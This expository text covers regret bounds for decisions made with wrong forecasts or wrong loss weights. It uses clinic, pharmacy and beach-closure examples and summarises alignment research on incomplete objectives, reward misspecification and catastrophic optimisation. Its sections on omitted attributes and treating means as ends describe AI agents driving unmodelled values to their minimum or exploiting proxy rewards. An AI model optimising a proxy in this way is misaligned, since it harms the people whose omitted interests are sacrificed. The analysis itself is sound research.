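The excess is also hard to measure, since an analyst observes the score's log loss but not the lowest achievable log loss. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) derives a similar bound using squared error for a rule that accepts the cases with the lowest estimated probability of error. It warns that the quantity in the bound is neither the raw squared error nor a calibration error, and that the bound does not certify that performance will carry over to a changed test distribution. An excess measured on last year's patients is therefore guaranteed to limit regret only on similar patients.

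### Wasserstein distance

Total variation distance does not depend on how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a pharmacy forecasts that patients will want exactly 100 doses of a vaccine, and they want 102. The forecast gave the true outcome zero probability, so the distance is 1, the largest possible value. It would also be 1 if they had wanted 200.

Wasserstein distance, W(P, Q), measures how far probability must move to turn P into Q. Each move contributes the amount of probability moved times the distance between the outcomes, and W is the smallest possible total. In the pharmacy's case, all the probability moves by 2 doses, so W is 2.

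This distance limits regret if the loss is Lipschitz, which means that a one-unit change in the outcome never changes the loss of any action by more than some constant K. If the pharmacy loses 1 for each unsold dose and 9 for each dose it lacks, K is 9. The proof for total variation then needs a change only in its last step. As probability moves from one outcome to another, the loss attached to it changes by at most K times the distance moved, so the average loss changes by at most K × W(P, Q), and

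Regret(a) ≤ 2K × W(P, Q)

The pharmacy orders 100 doses, runs 2 short and incurs a loss of 18. It would have lost nothing by ordering 102, so its regret is 18, and the bound is 36.

*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) defines both total variation and Wasserstein distance as the largest difference, over a class of functions, between a function's average under P and its average under Q. The class is the indicators of events for total variation, and the functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for Wasserstein distance.

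Neither distance is always better. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example that fits an insurer whose forecast leaves out a rare flood. The loss is n with probability 1/n and zero otherwise. As n grows, the total variation distance from "no flood" shrinks towards zero, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. In another example, the probability density on the interval from 0 to 1 is a wave around the uniform density. As the wave oscillates faster, the Wasserstein distance from the uniform distribution shrinks towards zero, because probability has to move less far to flatten the wave. The total variation distance stays at about 0.32.

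When outcomes lie in a limited range, a small total variation distance guarantees a small Wasserstein distance, because no probability has to be moved further than the width of the range. If there is also a minimum gap between outcomes, as there is between whole numbers of doses, a small Wasserstein distance guarantees a small total variation distance too. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* derives inequalities of this kind for many pairs of distances. Squared error on the entire real line is neither bounded nor Lipschitz, so a forecast error that is tiny in total variation can cause arbitrarily large regret.

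### Learning in one environment and acting in another

A forecast usually comes from a sample, so it contains sampling error as well as any error from a change of environment. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the combined effect of these errors. A decision-maker has n records from an old environment, S, and chooses the action with the lowest average loss on those records. This is the expected-loss rule with the records as the forecast. She then takes that action in a new environment, T.

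Suppose that outcomes lie in a limited range and that losses lie between 0 and M and have Lipschitz constant K. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret in T ≤ K × W(S, T) + (J_S − J_T) + 24C/√n + 2M × √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The term K × W(S, T) is the most that the change of environment can add to the expected loss of her action. J_S is the lowest expected loss that any action achieves in the old environment, and J_T is the lowest in the new one. Li and colleagues call the difference, J_S − J_T, the environment gap. If even the best action has a higher expected loss in the new environment, the gap is negative and the limit on her regret falls, because some of her extra loss was unavoidable and doesn't count as regret.

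The terms containing n allow for sampling error. C measures how varied the losses of the available actions are, and δ is the allowed probability that an unrepresentative sample makes the bound fail. A hundred times as many records would make these terms ten times smaller but would not change the distance between the environments or the gap.

This formula includes K × W only once, where the earlier bound had 2K × W. The gap between the lowest achievable losses in the two environments replaces the other K × W. That gap can't exceed K × W, so, apart from sampling error, the new bound is never larger than the earlier one.

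The bound with the environment gap can be much smaller than 2K × W, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. The decision-maker chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and has a loss of |1 − xz|. In the old environment z is always 1, so she chooses x = 1 and loses nothing. If z changes to 2, her loss is 1. She could have avoided it by choosing x = 1/2, so her regret is 1. If z changes to 0, her loss is again 1, but every other choice would have given the same loss, so her regret is 0. The Wasserstein distance W and K are both 1 in each case, so 2K × W is 2, while the bound with the environment gap equals the regret. Li and colleagues prove that the two are equal in this example for every possible new distribution, so the coefficient K on the distance can't be lowered in general.

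To calculate the gap, however, the decision-maker needs to know J_T, the best anyone could do in the new environment. The Lipschitz condition also suits the pharmacy better than the clinic. If a clinic treats everyone whose blood pressure is above some level, a tiny difference in blood pressure can change the loss from 9 to 0 for a patient who would have a stroke without treatment.

### Covariate shift

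Distances between whole environments treat every change alike, but some changes do no harm to the rule. Covariate shift changes only the mix of patients, so if the forecast is right for a patient's characteristics, the clinic still makes the best decision for her. If a clinic used to see only patients in their fifties and now sees only patients in their eighties, the total variation distance between the two populations is 1, and the general bound on regret is 18 per patient, twice the largest possible loss. But if the score is right at every age, the clinic's regret is zero.

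For this reason, an analyst should measure the error in the forecast for each kind of patient and average it over the new population. For the clinic:

Average regret ≤ 10 × average of |p(x) − q(x)| over the new patients

If the score is wrong for some groups, a covariate shift changes the size of each group but not the regret per patient within it. Suppose a clinic's regret is 0.5 for each patient over 80 and zero for everyone else. If patients over 80 go from 2% of the total to 40%, average regret rises from 0.01 to 0.20. In general, if no group's share grows by more than a factor of k, average regret grows by at most a factor of k, but this limit doesn't apply if a group was absent from the old data.

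A score that is only right on average can therefore lose its guarantee even though no patient's risk has changed. In the earlier table of a decision-calibrated score, the errors for the 200 patients with a forecast of 4%, whose true stroke rate was 16%, cancelled those for the 600 patients with a forecast of 8%. If the two groups swap sizes, the score predicts 40 strokes among patients below the threshold, but 104 occur. The clinic still treats none of these patients, and its regret from not treating the 16% group rises from 120 to 360.

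### Label shift

When only the base rate changes, Elkan's correction makes the forecast exact again. If the base rate falls from 10% to 5%, the base-rate odds fall from 1/9 to 1/19, so the clinic multiplies the odds in every forecast by 9/19, or about 0.474.

A forecast of 0.15 has odds of 0.176. The corrected odds are 0.084, a probability of 0.077. This is below the threshold of 0.10, so the clinic should now wait. The expected loss is 0.92 for intervening and 0.69 for waiting, so a clinic that intervenes on the old score has a regret of 0.23.

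The clinic could just as well keep the old scores and raise the threshold to 19%, the old score that corresponds to a corrected risk of 10%. If it neither corrects the scores nor raises the threshold, it unnecessarily treats everyone with an old score between 10% and 19%. The regret is 0.5 at an old score of 10%, where the true risk is 5%, and falls to zero at 19%.

Under label shift, the clinic can find the new base rate before any outcomes arrive. Suppose its score flags 70% of the people who will have strokes and 20% of the others. With a base rate of 10%, it flags 25% of all patients. If it later flags 22.5%, and the two flagging rates haven't changed, the new base rate must be 5%.

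But the base rate can also fall because many high-risk patients have moved to a new specialist centre, while those who remain have the same risks as before. This is a covariate shift. A patient with a forecast of 0.15 still has a 15% risk, and a clinic that lowers the forecast to 7.7% will wrongly leave her untreated, with a regret of 0.5. For this patient, the regret from the unnecessary correction is more than twice the regret from the missing correction under label shift. The clinic can't tell from the base rate alone which shift has happened.

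### Concept shift

Under concept shift, a patient's true risk could be anything unless the clinic makes a further assumption. If the clinic waits because the forecast is 6%, the true risk might now be 100%, with a regret of 9. If it intervenes because the forecast is 25%, the true risk might be zero, with a regret of 1. These are the largest regrets the losses permit for each action, so the forecast does not tighten the guarantee.

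Assuming a limit on how much risks have changed restores a guarantee. If no patient's risk has moved by more than 3 percentage points, a patient with a forecast of 6% has a risk of at most 9%, which is still below the threshold, so waiting is still right. If risks may have moved by 10 points, her risk could be 16%, and the regret from waiting could be as high as 0.6. The theorem derives a limit on regret from the assumed limit on the change, but the clinic has to get that assumed limit from another source.

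Li and colleagues make the same point about shifts in general. Citing earlier work, they say reliable learning is generally impossible when a shift is arbitrary and the learner knows nothing about it beyond the training sample. When they compare methods that plan for the worst case, they assume the decision-maker knows either the size or the direction of the shift, though they acknowledge that she may not always know this.

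### Why the bounds seldom certify a decision

To certify a decision, an analyst has to show that no forecast error up to the size she allows would make another action better. For the patient with a forecast of 6%, waiting has an expected loss 0.40 lower than intervening. The general bound of 18 times the error certifies waiting only for errors of up to 2.2 percentage points, although waiting is the right choice for errors of up to 4 points.

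The limit can be looser in problems with rare disasters, because the largest loss sets M for every outcome. If a clinic assigns a surgical death a loss of 1,000, a total variation distance of one percentage point gives a limit of 20, even if the clinic forecasts deaths perfectly and errs only on minor complications.

The bounds also have to cover the most damaging error of a given size, and many errors of that size do far less damage. Suppose the pharmacy believes that demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 doses. It should order 140, because a 10% chance of needing one more dose, at a cost of 9, then balances a 90% chance of wasting it, at a cost of 1. If demand is really between 52 and 152, the best order is 142. The Wasserstein distance is 2, so the bound is again 36, but the regret from ordering 140 is only 0.2. The regret is small because the expected costs of ordering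 slightly too much and slightly too little almost balance near the best order.

Even when both environments exist today, the distance between them is hard to measure. If patients' records contain continuous measurements, two samples will almost never share a record, so the total variation distance between them will be 1 even if they came from the same population. Wasserstein distance avoids this problem but requires very large samples when there are many variables. Li and colleagues explain that the distance between a sample of n records and its population shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d) for d > 2 variables. With ten variables, halving it takes about a thousand times as many records. Their bound avoids this rate by comparing expected losses directly, but it still contains W(S, T), which the decision-maker has to supply.

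If the new environment lies in the future, there are no records from it to measure. Once new patients start arriving, a clinic can tell from their ages and blood pressures that the mix has changed, but it learns their outcomes later. For a score that predicts strokes over ten years, that takes ten years, and by then the clinic has already made the decisions that the bound was supposed to provide a guarantee for.

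Past changes offer some guidance if the designers assume that future changes will be no larger. That assumption may be reasonable, but the designers can't verify it from the old records. Suppose two clinics have identical records up to today. Next year, a new drug will halve the risk of stroke among one clinic's patients, and nothing will change at the other. Any method that estimates the distance to next year's patients from those records must produce the same estimate for both clinics, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

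## Theorems for wrong weights

A clinic can know every patient's true risk and still make poor decisions if the designers of its decision rule misjudged how bad each outcome is. Here the forecast is right, so Q = P, but the designers wrote down a loss function L̂ that differs from the true loss function L. The clinic picks the action with the lowest average L̂, but its regret is measured with L.

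### Errors that change no decision

Some mistakes in the losses are harmless. Multiplying every loss by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, as Elkan noted, and neither does adding the same number to every loss. When the action doesn't affect which outcome occurs, the number added can even differ between outcomes, as long as it is the same for every action. In the 9-to-1 table, the outcome is whether the stroke would happen without intervention. Adding 3 to both losses in the "event would occur" column raises the expected loss of intervening and of waiting by 3q, so the threshold stays at 10%.

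A rule can therefore select the right patients for treatment even if its designers misjudge how bad a stroke is, as long as they correctly judge how much harm missing one adds.

### The 2ε bound

Suppose L̂ never differs from L by more than ε, whatever the action and outcome. The three steps that gave the total variation bound work here too, with the two loss functions in place of the two distributions. Let a be the action with the lowest average L̂ and b the action with the lowest average L. With every average taken under the true distribution,

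Regret(a) = {E[L(a, Y)] − E[L̂(a, Y)]} + {E[L̂(a, Y)] − E[L̂(b, Y)]} + {E[L̂(b, Y)] − E[L(b, Y)]}

The middle pair of braces can't be positive, because a has the lowest average L̂. Each of the others is at most ε. Therefore

Regret(a) ≤ 2ε

The proof's only assumption about the environment is that the forecast is right. If the base rate changes and the clinic corrects its forecasts exactly, the same limit still holds.

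Changing L̂ in ways that don't affect decisions can make the bound much tighter. Take a clinic whose true losses are 9 and 1 but whose designers wrote 4 and 1. The loss for a missed stroke is off by 5, so the bound is 10. Losses of 8 and 2 lead to the same decisions as 4 and 1 but are each off by only 1, so the bound falls to 2. The analyst can then add 0.5 to both actions' losses when a stroke would occur and subtract 0.5 from both when it wouldn't. This reduces the largest error to 0.5 and the bound to 1. No smaller bound is possible, because the clinic waits for a patient whose risk is just under 20%, and its regret for her is just under 1.

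When the loss is a weighted sum, there is a more informative version. Write C_k(a) for the expected amount of harm k under action a, w_k for its true weight and ŵ_k for the designers' weight. The regret is Σ w_k [C_k(a) − C_k(b)]. The same sum with the designers' weights is zero or negative, because they chose a over b. Subtracting it gives

Regret(a) ≤ Σ (w_k − ŵ_k) [C_k(a) − C_k(b)]

An error in a harm's weight matters only as far as the two actions being compared differ on that harm. If two drugs cause equal nausea, the weight on nausea doesn't affect the choice between them. Omitting a harm sets its weight ŵ_k to zero. If the other weights are right, the regret is at most the omitted harm's true weight times how much more of that harm the chosen action causes than the best action.

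### The cost of a wrong threshold

In the clinic, a wrong cost ratio moves the threshold from t to some other value t̂. Only patients with risks between the two get the wrong decision, and each of them has a regret of (C_FP + C_FN) × |p − t|. If f(p) is the density of true risks among the patients, then

Expected regret = (C_FP + C_FN) ∫ |p − t| f(p) dp

where the integral runs between t and t̂. If the density is roughly constant over that range, this is about

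(C_FP + C_FN) × f(t) × (t̂ − t)² / 2

Regret grows with the square of the threshold error because doubling the error doubles both the number of patients who get the wrong decision and their average distance from the right threshold.

The designers who wrote 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1 have a threshold of 0.20 instead of 0.10. How much this costs depends on the patients:

| True risks | Share of patients between the thresholds | Loss at 0.10 | Loss at 0.20 | Increase |
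|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 11% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.25 | 40% | 0.675 | 0.875 | 30% |
| All 0.15 | 100% | 0.85 | 1.35 | 59% |

The patients who get the wrong decision have an average regret of 0.5 in every row, so the rows differ only in how many such patients there are. The square law fails in the last row, where regret is zero for any threshold up to 0.15 and jumps to 0.5 per patient above it. Designers deciding how carefully to set the weights should therefore look at how many patients have risks close to the threshold.

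Under the square law, small threshold errors add little regret, but regret grows quickly as the errors get larger. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, notes that the relative costs of different mistakes are often unknown and can change over time. He adds that most studies comparing classification methods assume equal costs, which he suspects is rarely appropriate. For a clinic whose true ratio is 9 to 1, assuming equal costs puts the threshold at 0.50. With evenly spread risks, the threshold error is four times that of the designers who assumed 4 to 1, and the regret is sixteen times theirs, 0.80 instead of 0.05. The clinic's loss is 1.25, nearly three times the lowest achievable.

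Underestimating the ratio can also cause more regret than overestimating it by the same factor. With evenly spread risks, halving the ratio from 9 to 4.5 raises the threshold by 8.2 points and causes a regret of 0.033, while doubling it to 18 lowers the threshold by 4.7 points and causes a regret of 0.011. But in most clinics low risks are far more common than high ones, so there may be many more patients just below the right threshold than just above it. This difference in regret is therefore not a general reason to exaggerate the cost of a missed case.

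*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) contains the same integral with the roles exchanged. It fixes one patient's true risk and a wrong forecast, and averages the distance between the true risk and the threshold over the thresholds between the true risk and the forecast. *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) applies this to the case where designers are unsure of the threshold but can describe several plausible distributions for it, and compares forecasts by their highest expected regret across those distributions. If every threshold is equally likely, a patient's expected regret is half the squared forecast error.

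### The flat maximum effect

Researchers who build scores noticed long ago that predictor weights often matter little. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the point famous in 1979 with *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which argued that a sum of sensible predictors with crude weights, such as equal ones, can predict better than expert judgment. Hand calls this the flat maximum effect, because even large departures from the best weights reduce performance only slightly.

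Hand gives an informal argument for it. Rescale the predictors x_1, …, x_d so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and let r_ij be the correlation between x_i and x_j. Form two scores, v and w, whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. The covariance of the scores is Σ v_i w_j r_ij. Neither score can have a variance above 1, because each is an average of variables with variance 1. The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so if the covariance is positive, the correlation is at least as large. When v weights all the predictors equally, the covariance is an average of the row averages of the correlation matrix, so

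correlation(v, w) ≥ the smallest row average of the correlation matrix

If five predictors all have pairwise correlations of 0.6, each row of the correlation matrix averages 0.68. Any other score therefore has a correlation of at least 0.68 with the simple average. The true minimum is 0.82, which occurs when a score puts all its weight on one predictor. If the five predictors were uncorrelated, the bound would be 0.2.

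The algebra would be the same if the cases were a decision-maker's options and the x's were harms. Two sets of outcome weights then rank the options similarly if the harms rise and fall together across options. When a hospital chooses between surgical teams, for example, almost any weights will favour the better teams if they have fewer deaths, fewer infections and shorter stays.

Harms often compete, however. Imagine a drug that prevents strokes but causes bleeding:

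| Dose | Strokes per 1,000 | Major bleeds per 1,000 | Total, equal weights | Total, strokes count four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 5 | 45 | 165 |
| Medium | 25 | 12 | 37 | 112 |
| High | 20 | 30 | 50 | 110 |

If strokes and bleeds are equally bad, the medium dose is best. Designers who count a stroke as four times as bad as a bleed choose the high dose, with a regret of 13. Adding several useless drugs, each with many strokes and many bleeds, would make the two harms positively correlated across the options. This would improve Hand's bound, but the designers would still choose the wrong dose. Any sensible rule discards options that are worse in every respect, and among those that remain, less of one harm means more of another. The flat maximum effect therefore applies to outcome weights only if the harms are still positively correlated among the options that are close to best,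 or if one option is best on every harm.

The threshold rule tolerates small errors for a different reason. Moving the threshold to reduce missed strokes always increases unneeded interventions, and vice versa. A small threshold error does little harm only because the patients it affects have nearly the same expected loss under either decision.

### Omitted attributes

When a harm has a weight of zero, the rule allows any amount of it in exchange for the smallest gain elsewhere, which is the extreme case of competition. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. They use utilities, so more of each attribute is better.

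The model makes four assumptions. True utility and the machine's objective are continuous, and each rises strictly with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited, and having more of any attribute uses more resources. Every attribute has a lowest possible value. The machine raises its objective as high as the resources allow. The model has no uncertainty, so the machine's forecast is perfect.

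Under these assumptions, if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so the process would not yet have settled.

One of their illustrations is a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to no more than 100. The system's objective includes only the first two. If the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, total utility is 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls. If diversity and well-being can't go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each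 of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that driving an attribute to its minimum need not be bad, and their main theorem gives the condition under which it is arbitrarily bad. For every level of utility, the set of states that the resources allow and that are at least that good must be compact (here, closed and bounded). This means roughly that any large enough change to the world is either beyond the available resources or undesirable. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete objective and every level of utility, true utility ends at or below that level once some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The typical cause is diminishing returns, where each further sacrifice of an omitted attribute yields less of what the objective includes.

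The outcome depends heavily on the minimum value each attribute can take, as an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with utility x + y and a resource limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each. The designers can measure only happiness, so they maximise x. If neither attribute can go below zero, they end with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The resulting utility of 4.25 is a loss if they started with 3 of each (utility 6), but a gain if they started with 2 of each (utility 4). If beauty can instead fall to −10, happiness rises by only another 0.07, to 4.32, while beauty falls by ten more units, and utility ends at −5.68.

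Neth makes two objections to the theorem. First, it shows only that optimization would be disastrous if the minimum were low enough, and the minimum may not be that low. Second, the compactness condition can never hold when true utility has a lower limit, but maximising the wrong thing can obviously do harm even then.

He proposes a condition, Actual Balance, that avoids both problems. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, optimization must eventually leave the designers worse off than when they started. The condition holds for the designers who start with 3 of each attribute but not for those who start with 2. It depends only on how states rank, so it still holds after any rescaling of utility that preserves their order, whereas the compactness condition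 depends on the utility scale. Neither result shows how soon the harm occurs, because both describe where the process ends.

Omitting a variable from the objective can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, resources limit x + y to at most 5, and the objective omits x. Giving up a unit of x always allows another unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so giving up as much x as possible also maximizes true utility.

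Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to remove the danger within their model. If the machine has to keep every omitted attribute at its current value, any gain in its objective is a true gain. If the designers can also revise the objective repeatedly, then at each stage they can include the attributes for which extra resources do the most and the least good, and hold the rest fixed. With diminishing returns, this process converges to the best feasible state. Neth objects that the process requires designers to measure every attribute, when they may have omitted some because they couldn't measure them.

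### Wrong trade-offs among included attributes

An objective that includes everything that matters can still lead to a bad outcome if its weights are wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) analyse objectives that rise strictly with every attribute the designers care about but trade attributes off at the wrong rates. They prove that, if the feasible set is bounded, some such objective leads to the worst state on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. In their example, a restaurant's objective includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but optimizing it can still result in as many meals as possible and no satisfaction. The designers can be sure only that the agent won't waste resources.

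The shape of the frontier affects how much a given error in the weights reduces utility. Cross and colleagues mention a case where true utility is 2a + b and the objective is a + 2b. If a + b can be at most 10, the best choice is all a, with a utility of 20, while maximizing the wrong objective gives all b and a utility of 10, a loss of 50%. If instead a² + b² can be at most 100, the best choice has a utility of 22.4 and maximizing the wrong objective achieves 17.9, a loss of 20%. The loss is smaller because this frontier is curved, so each further unit of b requires giving up more a, and maximizing the wrong objective still leaves some a.

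On the straight frontier, a tiny error in the weights can reverse the whole allocation. If the true weights are 1.01 and 1 and the designers swap them, everything moves from a to b. But utility falls only from 10.1 to 10, because the two ends are almost equally good. The bound for weighted sums rules out a larger loss. The theorem on the Pareto frontier doesn't contradict that bound, because it covers any objective that rises with every attribute, and such an objective can be very far from the true one.

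### Small rewards for means to an end

Designers sometimes reward steps towards a goal because agents rarely reach the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which a small reward for such steps leads to the worst possible policy. In the common state, the agent earns nothing and its attempts to leave succeed only occasionally. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, and afterwards the agent returns to the common state.

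Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve. The intermediate state is unpleasant, but its value (the reward the agent can expect from there on) is high because the agent has already finished the long wait. It is worth about 97 more than the common state.

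Suppose the designers confuse reward and value slightly and give the agent a blend of 97% reward and 3% value. If the common state scores zero, the intermediate state scores 1.9 instead of −1. The agent can collect 1.9 per step by staying there, while the full cycle averages only 1.0 on the same scale. It therefore stays forever, and its true reward is −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value in the blend, however small, has this result if the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

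This is consistent with the 2ε bound. The reward for the intermediate state is wrong by 2.9, which is small compared with the goal's reward of 100 but three times the best achievable average reward. After the best harmless shift, the bound on regret is about 3, and the actual regret is 1.97. Designers should therefore compare an error with the differences between the policies' average rewards, because comparing it with the largest reward can lead them to badly underestimate its effect.

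Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make an environment sensitive in this way: high-reward states are hard to revisit, and some states with low rewards but high value are easy to revisit. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect real reward functions won't fit their exact definition of a blend.

They also explain how the confusion can arise unintentionally. A woman who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method for learning rewards from people's choices assumes that they judge only what happens during the short sequences they compare. If people also consider what will happen later, and the method has unlimited comparisons between single steps, it learns the value of each state plus a constant. In the three-state example, this again leads to the worst policy.

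### More options and larger harms

The 2ε bound requires the error to be small for every outcome. Designers usually check only a sample, which can show at best that the error is small for most outcomes. Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two switches. Its four settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last is a crash. Maximizing an objective that is right about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 will cause the crash. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and a single wrong value can still lead to a crash. A test of 1,000 settings chosen at random has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that error.

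Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such objectives exist, not that designers are likely to end up with one. Ordinary errors spread over all the options do less damage. Suppose the options' true values and the designers' values are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Choosing by the designers' values then gives, on average, 80% of the improvement over a random choice that the true values would give. The regret grows slowly, from 0.17 with three options to 0.31 with ten and 0.65 with a thousand, and a longer list still leads to a better choice on average. More options alone are therefore not enough for a catastrophe. The errors also have to be concentrated where the objective is highest, as in the railway example, or the pursuit of high scores has to use up something else that matters.

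In the later paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) assume an environment where this happens. They consider agents that choose from a vast number of policies and compare two baselines. A robot that acts with no information about the world or its designers' wishes will probably fall over and do little good or harm. A very capable robot that maximises an objective unrelated to those wishes may rearrange the world into something worthless. They argue that if the second baseline is far below the first, designers would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information about their preferences to make unlimited optimisation safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

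That gap between the baselines is an assumption about the environment that doesn't hold for many decisions. The clinic chooses between two actions for each patient, and the worst it can do is miss a stroke. If its designers forget that an intervention also makes some patients miss work, a loss of at most 2, the bound for weighted sums limits the regret to 2 per patient. The bound gives a guarantee only if the designers have upper limits on both the weight of what they left out and how much of it an action can destroy.

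## Theorems for small errors in both inputs

The bounds for an error in either the forecast or the weights assume that the other input is right, but most designers face errors in both. Regret usually goes to zero as both errors do, but there are simple problems where it doesn't.

### Strong stability

In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1978) made precise the hope that decisions based on approximate probabilities and losses will be nearly as good as decisions based on exact ones. They explained the motivation in an earlier report with the same title (Kadane and Chuang, 1976). In the subjective theory that descends from Savage, nobody can tell a person which probabilities or losses to have, but the ones she writes down are only approximate. They quote the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held that "any opinion (so much more the initial one) is only vaguely acceptable". Savage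 and two colleagues had already described data strong enough to swamp the differences between people's priors. Kadane and Chuang also allowed for errors in the loss function, and for errors in the model of the data because they saw no reason to trust it more than the prior.

Their definition uses a sequence of situations, numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, in which the errors become smaller and smaller. In situation n, the true distribution is P_n and the true loss function is L_n, while the decision-maker uses Q_n and L̂_n. Both distributions converge to the same distribution H, which means that the average of every bounded continuous function converges to its average under H. Both loss functions converge uniformly to the same function L, so the largest difference over all actions and outcomes shrinks to zero. The decision-maker takes an action a_n whose expected loss, by her own figures, is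 within η of the lowest possible. The pair (L, H) is strongly stable if, for all such sequences and all such actions,

lim_{η→0} limsup_{n→∞} { E_{P_n}[L_n(a_n, Y)] − inf_b E_{P_n}[L_n(b, Y)] } = 0

The expression in braces is regret. The infimum, inf, is the minimum when a best action exists, and the allowance η covers problems without one. If regret vanishes only when the decision-maker picks the right one of her nearly optimal actions, the pair is weakly stable. Kadane and Chuang call that choice the stabilizing decision and suggest that she take it. If the pair is unstable, they suggest that she recheck her probabilities and losses.

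This kind of convergence is easier to achieve than convergence in total variation, because an exact forecast that is slightly off, like the pharmacy's, always has a total variation distance of 1 from the truth. Stability therefore covers some small errors for which the total variation bound gives no useful limit.

### Why small errors in the loss add no instability

Kadane and Chuang's first theorem simplifies the definition. If a problem is stable when only the distributions vary, it is also stable when the loss functions vary.

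The proof resembles that of the 2ε bound. Suppose the written loss is within ε of the true loss for every action and outcome. Then, under any distribution, an action whose expected written loss is within η of the minimum has an expected true loss within η + 2ε of the minimum. The 2ε term goes to zero as ε does.

The theorem requires the error in the loss to be small everywhere, but a small error in a weight can make that error large. If the designers' weight on a harm is off by 1%, the error in the loss is 1% of the weight times the amount of harm, so it has no upper limit if the amount of harm has none. Suppose a planner can choose a project of any size a. Each unit brings a benefit of 1 and does harm worth 1.01, so the true loss is 0.01a and the best size is zero. If the designers value the harm at 0.99, they calculate the loss as −0.01a, and the planner makes the project as large as possible.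 At a million units, the regret is 10,000. A smaller error in the weight would not help if the harm were still valued at less than 1.

### Squared error is unstable

Errors in the forecast can cause instability on their own. Suppose a decision-maker estimates a number and her loss is the squared error, so her best estimate is the mean of her forecast. Let the forecast be any distribution with mean 0 and finite variance. The true distribution is the same except that, with probability 1/n, the number is n.

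The true distribution converges to the forecast as n grows, even in total variation. But the rare value n, which has probability 1/n, adds 1 to the mean, so the best estimate is always 1. The decision-maker estimates 0, the forecast's mean, so her regret, which is the squared difference between the two estimates, is 1 for every n. If the forecast has a different mean, the regret tends to 1 as n grows. Kadane and Chuang conclude that squared error on the whole real line is unstable with every opinion of finite variance.

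Stanca (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Choice*, gives a more extreme version in which the rare value is n². The best estimate is then n, and the regret of estimating 0 is n². The regret is 10,000 for a 1% chance of 10,000, and a million for a 0.1% chance of a million. A smaller error in the probabilities can therefore cause more regret.

Absolute error is strongly stable whenever some estimate has a finite expected loss. The best estimate is then a median, and moving a small probability a long way hardly affects the median. But a loss can grow no faster than linearly and still not be strongly stable. In another of Kadane and Chuang's examples, the loss is the size of the error for an underestimate and at most 1 for an overestimate. A 1/n chance that the true value is 2n above the estimate adds 2 to the expected loss. Raising the estimate by 2n removes that loss and adds at most 1, so the regret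 stays at 1 or more as n grows.

### Bounded losses and the boundary case

Kadane and Chuang's second theorem gives conditions that rule out such cases. A problem is strongly stable with any opinion if the loss is bounded and continuous in the outcome uniformly over decisions. The second condition means that, for any chosen amount, a small enough change in the outcome changes the loss of every decision by less than that amount.

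The proof takes an interval that contains almost all of the probability and cuts it into finitely many pieces, so short that no decision's loss changes much within a piece. The pieces' probabilities converge. Outcomes outside the interval add little because they are improbable and the loss is bounded. Every decision's expected loss therefore converges, and at the same speed for all decisions, so a decision that is nearly best under the forecast is nearly best under the truth. Squared error becomes stable if the possible values and estimates are restricted to a closed, bounded interval.

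The clinic's problem is also stable, because it has only two outcomes and no loss exceeds 9.

Without continuity, a bounded loss can be unstable. Kadane and Chuang show this with a problem in which one decision is right if an unknown quantity is at most some limit, and the other is right if it is above. Suppose a city must close a beach if a pollutant exceeds 100 units. Closing it needlessly has a loss of 1, and leaving it open when the level is too high has a loss of 9, so the city should leave it open only if the probability of a level of 100 or less is at least 90%. The city's forecast gives 85% to levels below 100, 10% to exactly 100 and 5% to higher levels. That makes the probability of a safe level 95%, so the city leaves the beach open. If the 10% should have been on 100.001 instead of 100, the probability of a safe level is only 85%. Leaving the beach open then has an expected loss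 of 1.35 and closing it 0.85, so the regret is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 if the 10% should have been on 100.000001.

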